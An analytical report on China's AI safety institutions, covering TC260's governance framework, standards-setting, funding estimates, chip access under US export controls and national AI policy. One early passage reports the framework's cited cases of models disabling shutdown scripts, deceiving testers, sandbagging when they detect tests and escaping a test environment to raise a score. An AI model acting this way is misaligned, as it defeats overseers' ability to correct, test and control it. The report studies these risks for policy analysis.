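TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is its broadest statement of AI risks. The committee has published a version every September since 2024. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, the CAC guided work on version 3.0. The drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre of the CAC, research institutes and companies.

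| Version | Released | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2024 | First classification of AI risks, with countermeasures |
| 2.0 | September 2025 | A principle on preventing loss of control; a method for grading risks; more on weapons misuse |
| 3.0 | September 2026 | Agents and robots; examples of models resisting control; a warning about self-improving AI |

Version 1.0 discussed loss of control, but none of its four principles was devoted to it, and version 2.0 added a fifth that is. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" because the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, according to China Daily. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as a standards roadmap that shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse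 of open-source models.

In version 3.0, TC260 treats loss of control as something that has started to happen on a small scale. In the fifth principle, it now calls agents that escape control a "prominent" risk and asks for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also lists ways a model may depart from its instructions: accessing systems without permission, deceiving its testers, hiding its abilities and refusing orders. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script and others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test.

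The document also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. This seems to refer to the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If so, the incident appeared in a Chinese policy document within about two months.

Before the frameworks, TC260 had already worried in a 2019 white paper that autonomy could lead algorithms to improve themselves. The danger was hypothetical then, but the preface to version 3.0 describes it as a trend that has already appeared. The preface recommends only attention and vigilance, which gives developers nothing specific to test.

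The largest known change in the treatment of biological misuse came with version 2.0. Version 1.0 had already discussed the subject, but the Carnegie Endowment counts the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that set version 2.0 apart. In 2026, four days before the release of version 3.0, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

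Version 3.0 grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. These criteria work well for a hospital chatbot or a delivery robot, but less well for a powerful model that a developer uses only internally. Such a model would score low on spread even if it were the most likely to escape control. Version 3.0 also describes innovation and development as the "first priority", and it calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk without proposing any. Although it covers loss of control in much more detail, it is no substitute for a limit on what a developer may build.

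### From a research finding to a standard

A standard often begins with a research report or a set of examples. An industry body may then write a group standard, which can become an industry standard and later a national one. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance outlined this route after the release of version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state radio's website. TC260 can also start a standard from its own research.

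Standards for agent safety were still being developed in 2026. After OpenClaw spread rapidly in China, the industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database in February, and the computer emergency response centre issued another in March. TC260 then drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring and removing OpenClaw safely. In a separate 90-page report, it identified 11 threats to agents' perception, planning, memory and actions, and proposed eight new standards. It prioritised six of these standards for the next one to two years, starting with a general security framework for agents.

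The memory threats resemble those in Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, where misleading records made agents less safe. Zhou holds a position in both organisations, so a connection is plausible. But researchers in many countries have studied the same attacks, so the laboratory's work may not have been the source.

The research on shutdown is easier to trace. CAICT described Palisade's experiment in January 2026, and TC260 described the same behaviour in version 3.0 in September. CAICT's Wei Kai is a vice-chair of WG9 and could have passed the finding on, but TC260 attributes its examples only to industry reports, and its drafters could have read about the experiment themselves. Version 3.0 is also a framework, which is one step short of a standard.

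One set of requirements began as a TC260 technical document in February 2024 and became a national standard in April 2025. The standard kept the rules on content, but the passage on long-term risks was already missing from its first draft, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. This is only one case, but it suggests that a research idea is more likely to become a standard when companies can already test for it and regulators already want it.

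### Which documents bind anyone

| Document | Force |
|---|---|
| CAICT's assessments | Voluntary |
| The industry ministry's July 2026 benchmark | Under development; meant to help companies with compliance |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, all versions | Not binding |
| TC260's practice guides | Guidance |
| National standards for generative AI (2025) | Important in practice for launching a public chatbot |
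| AI ethics review measures (April 2026) | Binding on universities, research institutes and companies |
| Rules on AI companions (in effect since July 2026) | Binding on providers |

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 of the safety framework is not mandatory, but that regulators may follow it when they oversee products. A company might therefore adopt parts of it early to avoid trouble with regulators later.

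Practice guides can have a similar effect because companies help to write them. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group, two of China's largest banks and several government testing centres helped write TC260's January 2026 draft guide to the safe use of AI. Companies are more likely to find guidance workable if they helped to write it, but they can also remove the provisions that would burden them most.

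Officials want to connect the voluntary tests with supervision. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state media that the assessment system would combine companies' own tests, third-party checks, and regulators' reviews and spot checks. CAICT would be an obvious choice for the third-party checks. But the tests are incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails.

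The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued the ethics review measures on April 2, 2026, and they already bind research institutions. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they begin, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An institution can also pay an outside service centre to do the review, but the same centre can't do both reviews of a project.

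CAICT plans to write supporting standards for these reviews and is considering setting up its own service centre. That could give it more influence over risky research than its benchmark has, because a review happens before a project starts and an institution can't avoid it by declining to register. The reviews' effect on frontier safety will depend on whether the standards treat dangerous capabilities as an ethical question or deal mainly with issues such as privacy and discrimination.

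## How much money the institutions get for safety research

China's state-linked institutions do not appear to publish how much they spend on AI safety. They may not track it, because most of their money comes from programmes for AI research in general. The money can come as national grants, city funding, company contracts or donations.

### National grants

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main funder of basic research, supports some safety work under other headings. One of its major research plans is for "explainable and general" AI methods. According to its 2026 guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南*, the plan addresses three weaknesses of deep learning: models are not robust, are hard to explain and need too much data. The first two are also safety problems. Safety training is of little use if an unusual prompt defeats it, and researchers who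 can't explain how a model works will struggle to find out whether it has hidden goals.

The plan covers much more than safety. It supports mathematical theory, such as proofs about when training settles on a solution, methods that combine learning with fixed rules, and uses of AI in science. One of its stated aims is to help China lead in international technological competition. The plan's total funding would be a poor measure of safety funding because many of its projects could succeed without making any model safer.

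The government also has a National Science and Technology Major Program for AI, which aims to make China the world leader in AI theory, technology and applications. Its goals include a fairly complete set of AI laws and ethical norms. *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (Office of the National Science and Technology Major Program on Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence, 2026) invited proposals for six tasks, each lasting two years. One task is to build AI agents that suggest scientific hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. The agents must run safely within a larger system, but the research is about their scientific ability.

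Individual grants are easier to quantify. NSFC's *国家自然科学基金委员会信息科学部关于征集2026年度重大非共识项目立项建议的通告* (2026) offers 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $146,000 to $1.5 million) in direct costs for "major non-consensus projects", usually over no more than five years. A project must be important, risky, and controversial enough that ordinary reviewers would be unlikely to fund it. NSFC pays in stages, increases the amount as the work advances, and may extend a project that looks close to a breakthrough.

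Research into whether AI systems could hide their goals might meet all these conditions. A five-year grant would also suit the long projects that academic careers discourage, such as following one model from pretraining to release, though it would cover little of the computing for a large model. The major programme's two-year tasks are better suited to a benchmark or a software tool. However, the non-consensus scheme is open to every branch of information science, so safety researchers have to compete with applicants from the whole field.

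### City funding and company contracts

City funding probably matters more to the two big laboratories than national grants do. The city of Beijing funds BAAI, and Shanghai founded its own laboratory, but neither city seems to publish what share of the money goes to safety.

Shanghai also subsidises individual projects. The city pays up to 30% of the approved investment in frontier research, with a limit of 50 million yuan ($7.3 million), according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Its examples of frontier research include basic AI theory, chips, robots and brain-computer interfaces, but not safety. The city can pay up to half for major projects of strategic importance and public benefit.

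A safety project might qualify as one of these, but the applicant would still have to raise the other half of the money. At the 30% rate, a project would need a budget of about 167 million yuan to receive the full 50 million yuan. A professor with a few students could hardly organise a project that large, so the subsidy favours companies and big laboratories.

Contracts with companies are the least visible source of funding. CAICT has run a joint test with Ant Group, Peking University researchers have worked with the developers of WeChat, and a Tsinghua laboratory has worked with RealAI, but the companies may have contributed only staff or data rather than money. It is also unclear whether CAICT charges for its safety assessments. If it does, it has a financial reason to want developers to return, which would be another reason for caution about a voluntary test with mostly anonymous results.

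### Budgets by institution

| Institution | Best figure for the total budget | What else the total would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 5–8 billion yuan a year (labindex, undated estimate) | Large models, robots, AI for science |
| BAAI | No known figure | Models, chip software, conferences |
| Groups at Peking, Tsinghua and Fudan | No known figures | Teaching and other research |
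| CnAISDA | No sign of its own budget in 2025 | – |
| CAICT | No known figure | Policy research and other testing |
| TC260 | No known figure | Cybersecurity standards of all kinds |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | No known figure | AI governance research |

None of these institutions appears to publish the share of its funding that goes to safety research. Ministry, city or university accounts may include official totals, but for most of the institutions a total would be little help in estimating safety funding. The exception is Zeng Yi's Beijing institute, where nearly all spending would presumably count as safety or governance.

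The only total in the table, labindex's estimate that the Shanghai laboratory spends 5 to 8 billion yuan a year, is weak. labindex is an anonymous directory that gives no source for the figure and names the wrong director for the laboratory. It also says Shanghai's AI pilot fund heavily subsidises the laboratory, but City News Service's *Shanghai boosts AI corporate development with additional funds* (2026) puts the whole fund at 22.5 billion yuan and presents it as a way to finance companies. Spending at the estimated rate would use up the fund in three to five years, so either most of the laboratory's money comes from elsewhere or the estimate is too high.

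The number of employees raises the same doubt. Even with 500 staff, the top of the range on the job site Epicareer, the laboratory would be spending 10 to 16 million yuan ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) per employee. That is possible for an institution that trains models with a trillion parameters, because computing is expensive, but the total would be more plausible if the laboratory had far more staff than Epicareer lists.

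### An estimate for Shanghai AI Laboratory

Only the Shanghai laboratory has enough figures for even a rough estimate of safety spending. That estimate depends on how much of the laboratory's own work is safety research. Concordia AI found that the laboratory co-authored about one in ten Chinese frontier safety papers, but this is its share of the country's safety research. Safety's share of the laboratory's own work could be much higher or lower.

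One in ten comes to roughly 40 to 70 papers in the year to June 2026. In the low case, if the laboratory co-authored 40 papers and each took half a year of one employee's time, with partners elsewhere doing the rest, the work was equivalent to 20 full-time staff. The report on SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's best-known safety model, lists more than 90 contributors, and the high case counts 90 of them as full-time safety staff.

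Both cases assume 500 employees and the same average spending on safety staff as on everyone else.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Total annual budget | 5 billion yuan | 8 billion yuan |
| Full-time safety staff | 20 | 90 |
| Safety share (out of 500 staff) | 4% | 18% |
| Annual safety spending | 200 million yuan | 1.44 billion yuan |
| In US dollars | $29 million | $210 million |

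The high result is about seven times the low one, and the true figure could lie outside the range. If the laboratory had 1,000 employees, both results would halve. The high case is probably too high, because many of the 90 contributors may have been students or worked on the model only briefly. Safety work also probably uses less computing per person than training the laboratory's largest models. But the low case leaves out work that doesn't lead to papers, such as helping to write standards.

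The budget is the least reliable number in the calculation, so here is an estimate based on staff costs instead. If a safety researcher costs 600,000 yuan ($88,000) a year in pay and overheads, 20 researchers would cost 12 million yuan ($1.8 million) a year and 90 would cost 54 million ($7.9 million). The cost per researcher is also an assumption, but it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

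This second estimate leaves out computing, which could easily cost more than staff. Actual spending is therefore probably above the staff costs and below the top of the first range. A total in the tens of millions or low hundreds of millions of yuan seems most plausible. This is a guess based on two weak sources, and any official figure should replace it.

### Comparison with Britain and the United States

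The UK AI Security Institute started with about $68 million a year, and its budget in 2026 is probably larger. Congress approved up to $10 million in March 2024 to set up the American institute, but that figure doesn't show what its successor spends now.

On the first estimate, the Shanghai laboratory's safety spending could be anywhere from less than half to three times what the British institute spent at its founding. Differences in wages and scope make the comparison even less precise. If a researcher in Shanghai costs half as much as one in London, the same money pays for twice as many people. The laboratory also trains its own safer models, which takes far more computing than testing other developers' models.

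Staff numbers are a better guide than budgets. The Shanghai laboratory has an estimated 20 to 90 safety researchers, while the British institute has over 100 employees, not all of whom do research. The two may therefore be closer in size than their budgets suggest. However, the British institute works full-time on the risks of advanced AI, while much of the Shanghai laboratory's safety work goes into making its own models behave better.

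Britain also pays outside researchers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announces 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for work on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. The institute also leads an international coalition that funds alignment research. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects in the coalition will each receive up to $165,000 a year, presumably in Canadian dollars.

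Chinese grants can be as large as the British and Canadian ones. Spread over five years, NSFC's non-consensus grants come to about $29,000 to $290,000 a year. But the British and Canadian money is reserved for safety, while applicants to NSFC's scheme have to persuade a panel that safety deserves the money more than a new kind of sensor or network does. That may push them towards topics that also improve performance, such as robustness.

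### Why independent researchers have almost no money

State grants mostly help people who already have an academic post. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) states that the head of a project or sub-project must have a senior professional title or a doctorate. An engineer who left a company to study AI risk might have neither, and would usually need an institution to apply through.

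EconoTimes reports that Nick Corvino, in an essay published on October 5, 2026, described independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". Corvino points to the shortage of jobs and donors, and to how new organised charity is in China. He says the charity sector's modern growth began after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and he treats the 2016 Charity Law as a milestone in its regulation.

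Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap, because a foreign foundation may not finance activities in China unless it has an office or a partner there. Suppose a Californian foundation wants to pay someone in Chengdu to study deceptive AI for a year. Registering an office would be a lot of work for one grant, so the foundation would probably need a Chinese partner to receive the money and account for it separately.

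A university would be a natural partner, and its professors already have laboratories and salaries. An independent researcher would first have to convince an institution to take on the paperwork and any political risk. The rules therefore favour established institutions, as Corvino argues, even though they don't mention AI safety. The clause on Party leadership added to the Charity Law in 2023 may make Chinese charities more cautious about sensitive subjects, though it doesn't forbid AI safety research.

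Institutions can also earn money by selling safety services, but Corvino notes that commercial providers depend on customers who are willing to pay. Chinese developers must meet content rules before launching a chatbot, so they have more reason to pay for help with those rules than for research into whether a future model might escape control. A business that starts with an interest in severe risks could therefore end up mostly checking for banned political content.

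Chinese charity as a whole is well funded. *Giving China 2024*, a report by a Tsinghua University institute and the data company Yishan Data, estimates that social organisations and Red Cross bodies received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023. Companies gave 77% of this and individuals 22%. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, or about $2.1 billion. One-thousandth of the donations for research would pay 24 safety researchers for a year at 600,000 yuan each.

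So the shortage is of donors who care about this subject and can legally fund the people working on it. Any solution would have to include companies because they give most of the money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes an American precedent, a research fund that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into together with several philanthropists and foundations. Chinese developers could set up a similar fund without foreign money, although researchers might hesitate to criticise the companies that paid them. Such funds can also be temporary. The American one lost its original manager in 2025 and is now spending its remaining money.

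Corvino's "basically no money" is an informed description but doesn't measure funding. EconoTimes notes that the donation figures don't show how much independent groups receive, and the number of independent researchers is also unclear. If there were only a dozen, a single donor could transform the field. Safety funding was getting more attention, and Concordia AI included it among the topics of its October 15 brief.

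### Proposals for a minimum share

Scientists at the Beijing dialogue in March 2024 issued a statement calling on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. This would make safety funding less dependent on individual donors. Several leading Chinese scientists signed the statement. *The State of AI Safety in China*, published two months later, lists minimum funding levels among the topics Chinese experts had recently discussed.

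No Chinese ministry, city or laboratory seems to have adopted such a share. Later appeals did not include a number. Zhou Bowen asked for a larger share for safety in 2024, CnAISDA asked governments to spend more in 2025, and Zhang Hongjiang called global spending inadequate in 2026.

BAAI's leaders signed the Beijing statement, and BAAI develops AI with public money, so the call to spend a third on safety applied to their own institution. They could have set an example, but BAAI doesn't appear to have published a target or its current share. Zhou runs a laboratory that could also set an example. If labindex's budget for the laboratory were right, a third would be 1.7 to 2.7 billion yuan a year, more than even the high estimate of its safety spending.

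A third is also a very large share for a laboratory that mainly builds models, and its leaders might reasonably prefer a lower target that they could meet. Any target would need a clear definition of safety spending, or an institution could raise its share by counting political content filters, data protection and ordinary cybersecurity as *anquan*. An accountant could also assign the whole cost of training SafeWork-R1 to either safety or general ability, because the training improved both. A narrower rule, such as a fixed sum each year for testing dangerous capabilities and loss of control, would be easier to check.

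## How much computing power they have

US export controls limit the chips Chinese institutions can buy or rent, so they can't always get more computing power even when they have the funding. How much this hurts safety research depends on the type of work. TC260 needs almost no computing power to write a standard. Testing a closed model such as Claude also takes little of the tester's own computing power, since the model runs on its developer's chips and the tester pays for each use. Researchers need far more to train a large model to behave safely, to run AI agents through long tasks many times, or to study what happens inside a large model.

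### Chip-hours for a test and a training run

Two papers from autumn 2026 give an idea of how much computing power an evaluation takes, although they are not evidence of what the Chinese institutions own. In *Safety Mid-Training*, a full set of tests on one small model took one to two hours on four AI chips, or 4 to 8 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, collecting 448 records of four 27-billion-parameter models working together took 9 to 26 hours on four chips, or 36 to 104 chip-hours.

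Tests of agents take longer than tests with a single question and answer because an agent calls the model again at every step. *Safactory* (2026), a report on Shanghai AI Laboratory's platform for testing and training agents, explains that the longer tests are worthwhile because the shorter ones may miss errors that build up over many steps and tool uses.

The number of chips needed also depends on the model's size. The largest open-weight model in the laboratory's February 2026 risk tests, Kimi K2, has one trillion parameters, which take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia A800 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 chips, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. The laboratory's main cyber test allows five attempts at each of 32 targets, or 160 in total. If each attempt took half an hour and they ran one after another, the test would take 80 hours on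 16 chips, or 1,280 chip-hours. Running eight attempts at once on the same chips might reduce that to 160 chip-hours.

For training, *SafeWork-R1* gives the time for one step of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter version of the laboratory's safety model. A step took 1,486 seconds on a cluster of 512 A800s:

*512 chips × 1,486 seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 211 chip-hours*

Supporting calculations, which probably include the verifiers that score the model's answers, took more than a quarter of that time. Assuming a run has 100 steps, it would take about 21,000 chip-hours. If computing time rises in proportion to the number of parameters, the same run on the 72-billion-parameter version would take about ten times as many chip-hours, or 17 days on all 512 chips.

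| Task | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Full set of tests on a small model | 4–8 |
| 448 records of four models working together | 36–104 |
| Cyber test of a trillion-parameter agent (estimate) | 160–1,280 |
| 100 training steps, 7-billion-parameter model (estimate) | 21,000 |
| 100 training steps, 72-billion-parameter model (estimate) | 210,000 |

The chips differ in speed, so these figures can be compared only by order of magnitude. The number of steps also doesn't reliably show how much computing a run used. In *Safety Mid-Training*, a 5,000-step run on a 4-billion-parameter model took 68 to 76 chip-hours, about a third of what a single step took in Shanghai. The Shanghai steps presumably processed many more answers at once, and longer ones. A university group with one good workstation can therefore do real safety training, but only on small models.

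Interpretability research needs the whole model in memory and a lot of storage. If a model has 60 layers and each layer represents a token with 7,000 numbers, recording them all at two bytes each takes 840 kilobytes per token, or 840 gigabytes for a million tokens, about the length of eight novels. These requirements may be one reason the interpretability study of SafeWork-R1 mainly used a smaller version of the model.

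### Shanghai AI Laboratory's clusters

The 512 A800s are the clearest sign of how much computing power the Shanghai laboratory's safety staff can use. The A800 is a version of Nvidia's A100 chip made for China after the first US export controls in 2022. The Shanghai team also reports that its training software ran on more than 1,000 chips with an efficiency loss of under 5%.

The laboratory has also trained a model on a mixture of chips. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips of four types. Mixing chips is difficult because each maker has its own software and the fastest chip may have the least memory. The team's system splits the model's layers into consecutive groups, assigns the groups to different types of chip, and searches for the division that keeps all the chips busy. It performed up to 16% better than the team's baselines,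 which used one type of chip.

The team also checked whether the chips' results matched those from Nvidia's. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each type of chip and compared the training loss with the loss on an A100. The average difference was between 0.4% and 1.2%, within the team's limit of 1.5%. That is close enough for ordinary training, but a researcher studying small changes in a model's behaviour would need to compare the chips on those changes too.

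Tang and colleagues don't say who made the chips. The makers are probably Chinese, because the software belongs to a project called DeepLink, and *Safactory* uses the same name for its tools for training on a mix of Chinese chips. *Safactory* also describes a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips for running models, so the safety staff seem to have some access to Chinese hardware too.

None of this shows how much computing power the laboratory has in total. The A800s and the mixed chips may belong to different clusters, and the laboratory may rent some of them. Its largest known model, the trillion-parameter Intern-S1-Pro, suggests access to a large cluster, although it is a mixture-of-experts model and so needs less computing power than its size implies.

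The safety staff's share is even less certain. With all 512 A800s for two weeks, they could run about 800 steps on the 7-billion-parameter model or 80 on the 72-billion-parameter one. With the same chips for a full year, they could run 26 times as many. A benchmark shows that they had access to the cluster at some point in 2025, but not how long they had it or whether they or the teams building Intern models had priority.

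### BAAI and the Entity List

It is unclear how many chips BAAI has. Its FlagOS software supports 32 types of chip, but that doesn't mean BAAI owns large numbers of any of them. US policy has made it harder for BAAI to get more chips.

On March 25, 2025, the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List. The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, found in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) that BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired or tried to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence. The notice covers the two together and gives no examples, so it doesn't show whether BAAI itself worked on chips. It lists both at addresses on the same floor of a Beijing building but doesn't explain how they are related.

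BAAI said it was "shocked" and that the decision had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It called itself a private non-profit, although the city of Beijing funds it.

The chip controls cover only powerful chips for most Chinese buyers, but a supplier to BAAI needs a licence for every item subject to US export rules, even an ordinary server part, and the agency will normally refuse it. The listing also covers some foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. BAAI can keep the chips it had before the listing and can still buy Chinese chips that fall outside the US rules. The most likely effect is that its equipment ages and its engineers spend more time adapting software to domestic chips.

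### University groups

The computing power of the groups at Peking, Tsinghua and Fudan is unknown, but their experiments give some idea of it. Peking's elasticity study had to train its models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. SPIKE-Bench, the later toxin benchmark, could test much stronger models because it only had to run them, and generating its roughly 20,000 answers took little computing power.

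A professor might get chips from a university's shared cluster, from a city voucher that covers part of the cost of rented computing, or from a company. Even if the shared cluster is large, a safety student may get only a few chips after a long wait. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese local governments offer AI businesses "limited compute", but it is unclear whether safety groups receive any. It is also unclear whether the developers of WeChat lent chips to the Peking researchers who worked with them. A company that lends chips can decide which experiments are worth running.

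### How US chip rules reach them

The main rule for hardware dates from October 2023 and is based on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, as do some weaker chips. The law firm Han Kun (2025) lists the A100, A800, H100 and H800 among the chips affected. The Shanghai laboratory's A800s were therefore probably bought before the rule, either by the laboratory or by a company that owns them.

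The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the rule slightly on January 15, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. It now considers exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions. For example, the total processing performance of the exported chips may not exceed half that of the chips shipped to American customers, and the exporter must name any Chinese customers who will use the chips remotely.

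A university or the Shanghai laboratory could buy Nvidia H200 chips or rent them from a Chinese cloud company, but BAAI probably can't do either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule requires buyers to block remote access by parties prohibited under part 744 of the export regulations, which contains the Entity List. A cloud company that rented its H200s to BAAI would therefore risk breaking the terms of its licence.

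In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, the agency confirmed that a body headquartered in China needs a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces this requirement to November 2023. The guidance left open remote access, in which a Chinese customer uses a foreign data centre's chips over the internet.

The US government restricted remote access to advanced chips on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop customers from using it to get around the limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP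 of computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have until February 17, 2027, to get one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

Twelve million TPP equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 line or, by Nvidia's published speeds, about 2,400 A800s or 760 H100s. The cluster of 512 A800s comes to 2.6 million TPP, about a fifth of the threshold, so a safety project could in principle rent that much abroad. But the threshold seems to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, and it also adds up linked data centres. A small research customer could therefore lose access because a large AI company had already used up the allowance.

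Morrison Foerster describes the rule as covering "companies", which leaves it unclear whether work for a public university or non-profit laboratory is covered. The agency is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could clarify this. Until then, cautious operators may turn away all Chinese customers. There is no sign that these institutions relied on foreign data centres, so the rule may affect them mainly by sending Chinese companies back to compete with them for chips in China.

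### Whether chips are the main limit

Tencent and Baidu have described computing power as a major bottleneck, according to *Leashing Chinese AI Needs Smart Chip Controls* (Chan and Wang, 2025). By July 2026, Graylin and colleagues found that developers had learned to manage the shortage, though this took engineers' time. People in the industry put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. To compensate, Huawei links up to 8,192 of its chips in one system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Paul Triolo expects the first users to be state-backed clouds and laboratories that need fully domestic equipment.

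Safety researchers have said less about computing power. The Peking team blamed cost for the limits of its elasticity study, and Nick Corvino, writing about independent researchers, stresses the lack of jobs and donors. Chips are a secondary problem for someone without a salary, but they may well be the main one for a group that wants to train a 72-billion-parameter model.

Several people told Graylin at the July conference that US controls make AI less safe because developers short of chips cut back on testing. As the chip-hours above show, ordinary evaluations use a tiny fraction of the computing power that training does, so this is hard to accept for them. Graylin also found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, so they would probably use extra chips to build more capable models. The argument is stronger for safety training and large agent tests, where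 a shortage could force a choice between safety work and other uses of the chips. It applies best to the public laboratories and universities, which have researchers who want to do this work.

### What open weights make up for

Researchers who can't train a strong model can download one. Liu and colleagues report that seven of the 13 models in the Shanghai laboratory's February 2026 tests were open-weight, with between 27 billion and one trillion parameters. The smallest fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Anyone with enough chip memory to run an open-weight model can read its internal signals, retrain it, or try to remove its protections, none of which an outsider can do with a closed model. Open weights have made up for much of the shortage of computing power in this kind of work, and most of the university experiments would have been impossible without them.

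Finished models help much less with questions about how a model came to behave as it does. To find out how training data leads image models to produce unsafe pictures, *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained models from scratch 21 times, varying the data and other conditions. The original experiments took about 3,400 chip-hours, and further checks added 2,900 on newer chips. The study could not have used a finished model instead, because nobody can remove a set of pictures from a model's training after the fact and see what changes. The same experiment on a large language model would take far more computing power.

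This gap matters for research on deceptive alignment. A researcher can look for signs of hidden goals in a finished open model, but learning when those goals appeared requires copies saved during training, which developers rarely release. Triolo lists these copies among the things a serious evaluator needs, and argues that building models gives institutions expertise that outside testing can't replace. That gives the Shanghai laboratory an advantage over the universities, at least for studying its own models.

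Open weights also don't let researchers study the inside of closed models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, or give them access to models that a developer hasn't released. Companies also decide whether to keep publishing weights. Chinese developers told Graylin that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, but Alibaba has already kept Qwen3-Max closed. In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models. If developers responded by publishing no weights at all, Chinese universities would lose access too.

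## How closely they are tied to the national AI drive

The Chinese government wants AI used throughout the economy as soon as possible, but it also wants to keep it under control. It has set numerical targets for adoption but not for control. The institutions that research AI safety serve both aims, and some are much more central to this policy than others.

### Plans and targets

In July 2017, the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its goal is to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with core AI industries worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $146 billion). The plan calls for "safe, reliable and controllable" development. It also sets a 2025 deadline for China to have an initial set of AI laws and ethical norms, and the ability to assess and control AI security risks.

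In a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, Xi Jinping valued China's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more, according to the official English version, *Full text* (2026). If he was counting the same industries as the plan, China reached the economic goal about four years early. Nobody can check the safety goal in the same way, because the plan doesn't define what counts as an ability to control AI.

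The State Council's AI Plus policy of August 2025 focuses more on using AI than on inventing it. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The adoption rate of smart devices, AI agents and similar products should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though the policy gives no method for measuring this. On safety, it warns about opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination, which are mostly faults of products already in use. It calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response but sets no numerical targets for them, so local officials have a figure to meet for adoption but none for safety.

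David Cowhig's Translation Blog (2026) describes AI Plus as an umbrella strategy rather than a single funding programme. Safety researchers therefore can't ask for a fixed share of an AI Plus budget.

The draft of the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) puts AI first among "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy, according to CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank that is highly critical of Chinese AI. The final outline includes a promise to "deepen and expand" AI Plus, as Yang Jianlei notes in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in a Party magazine. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Party asked the government to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications and to improve AI laws, policies, application norms and ethical principles. In these recommendations, safety is more a job for lawmakers and regulators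 than for researchers.

### Which agencies push adoption and which push control

The National Development and Reform Commission coordinates AI Plus. The industry ministry promotes the use of AI in factories and other businesses, and the science ministry supports research. The agencies responsible for control are the CAC, which registers chatbots; the police ministry; and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

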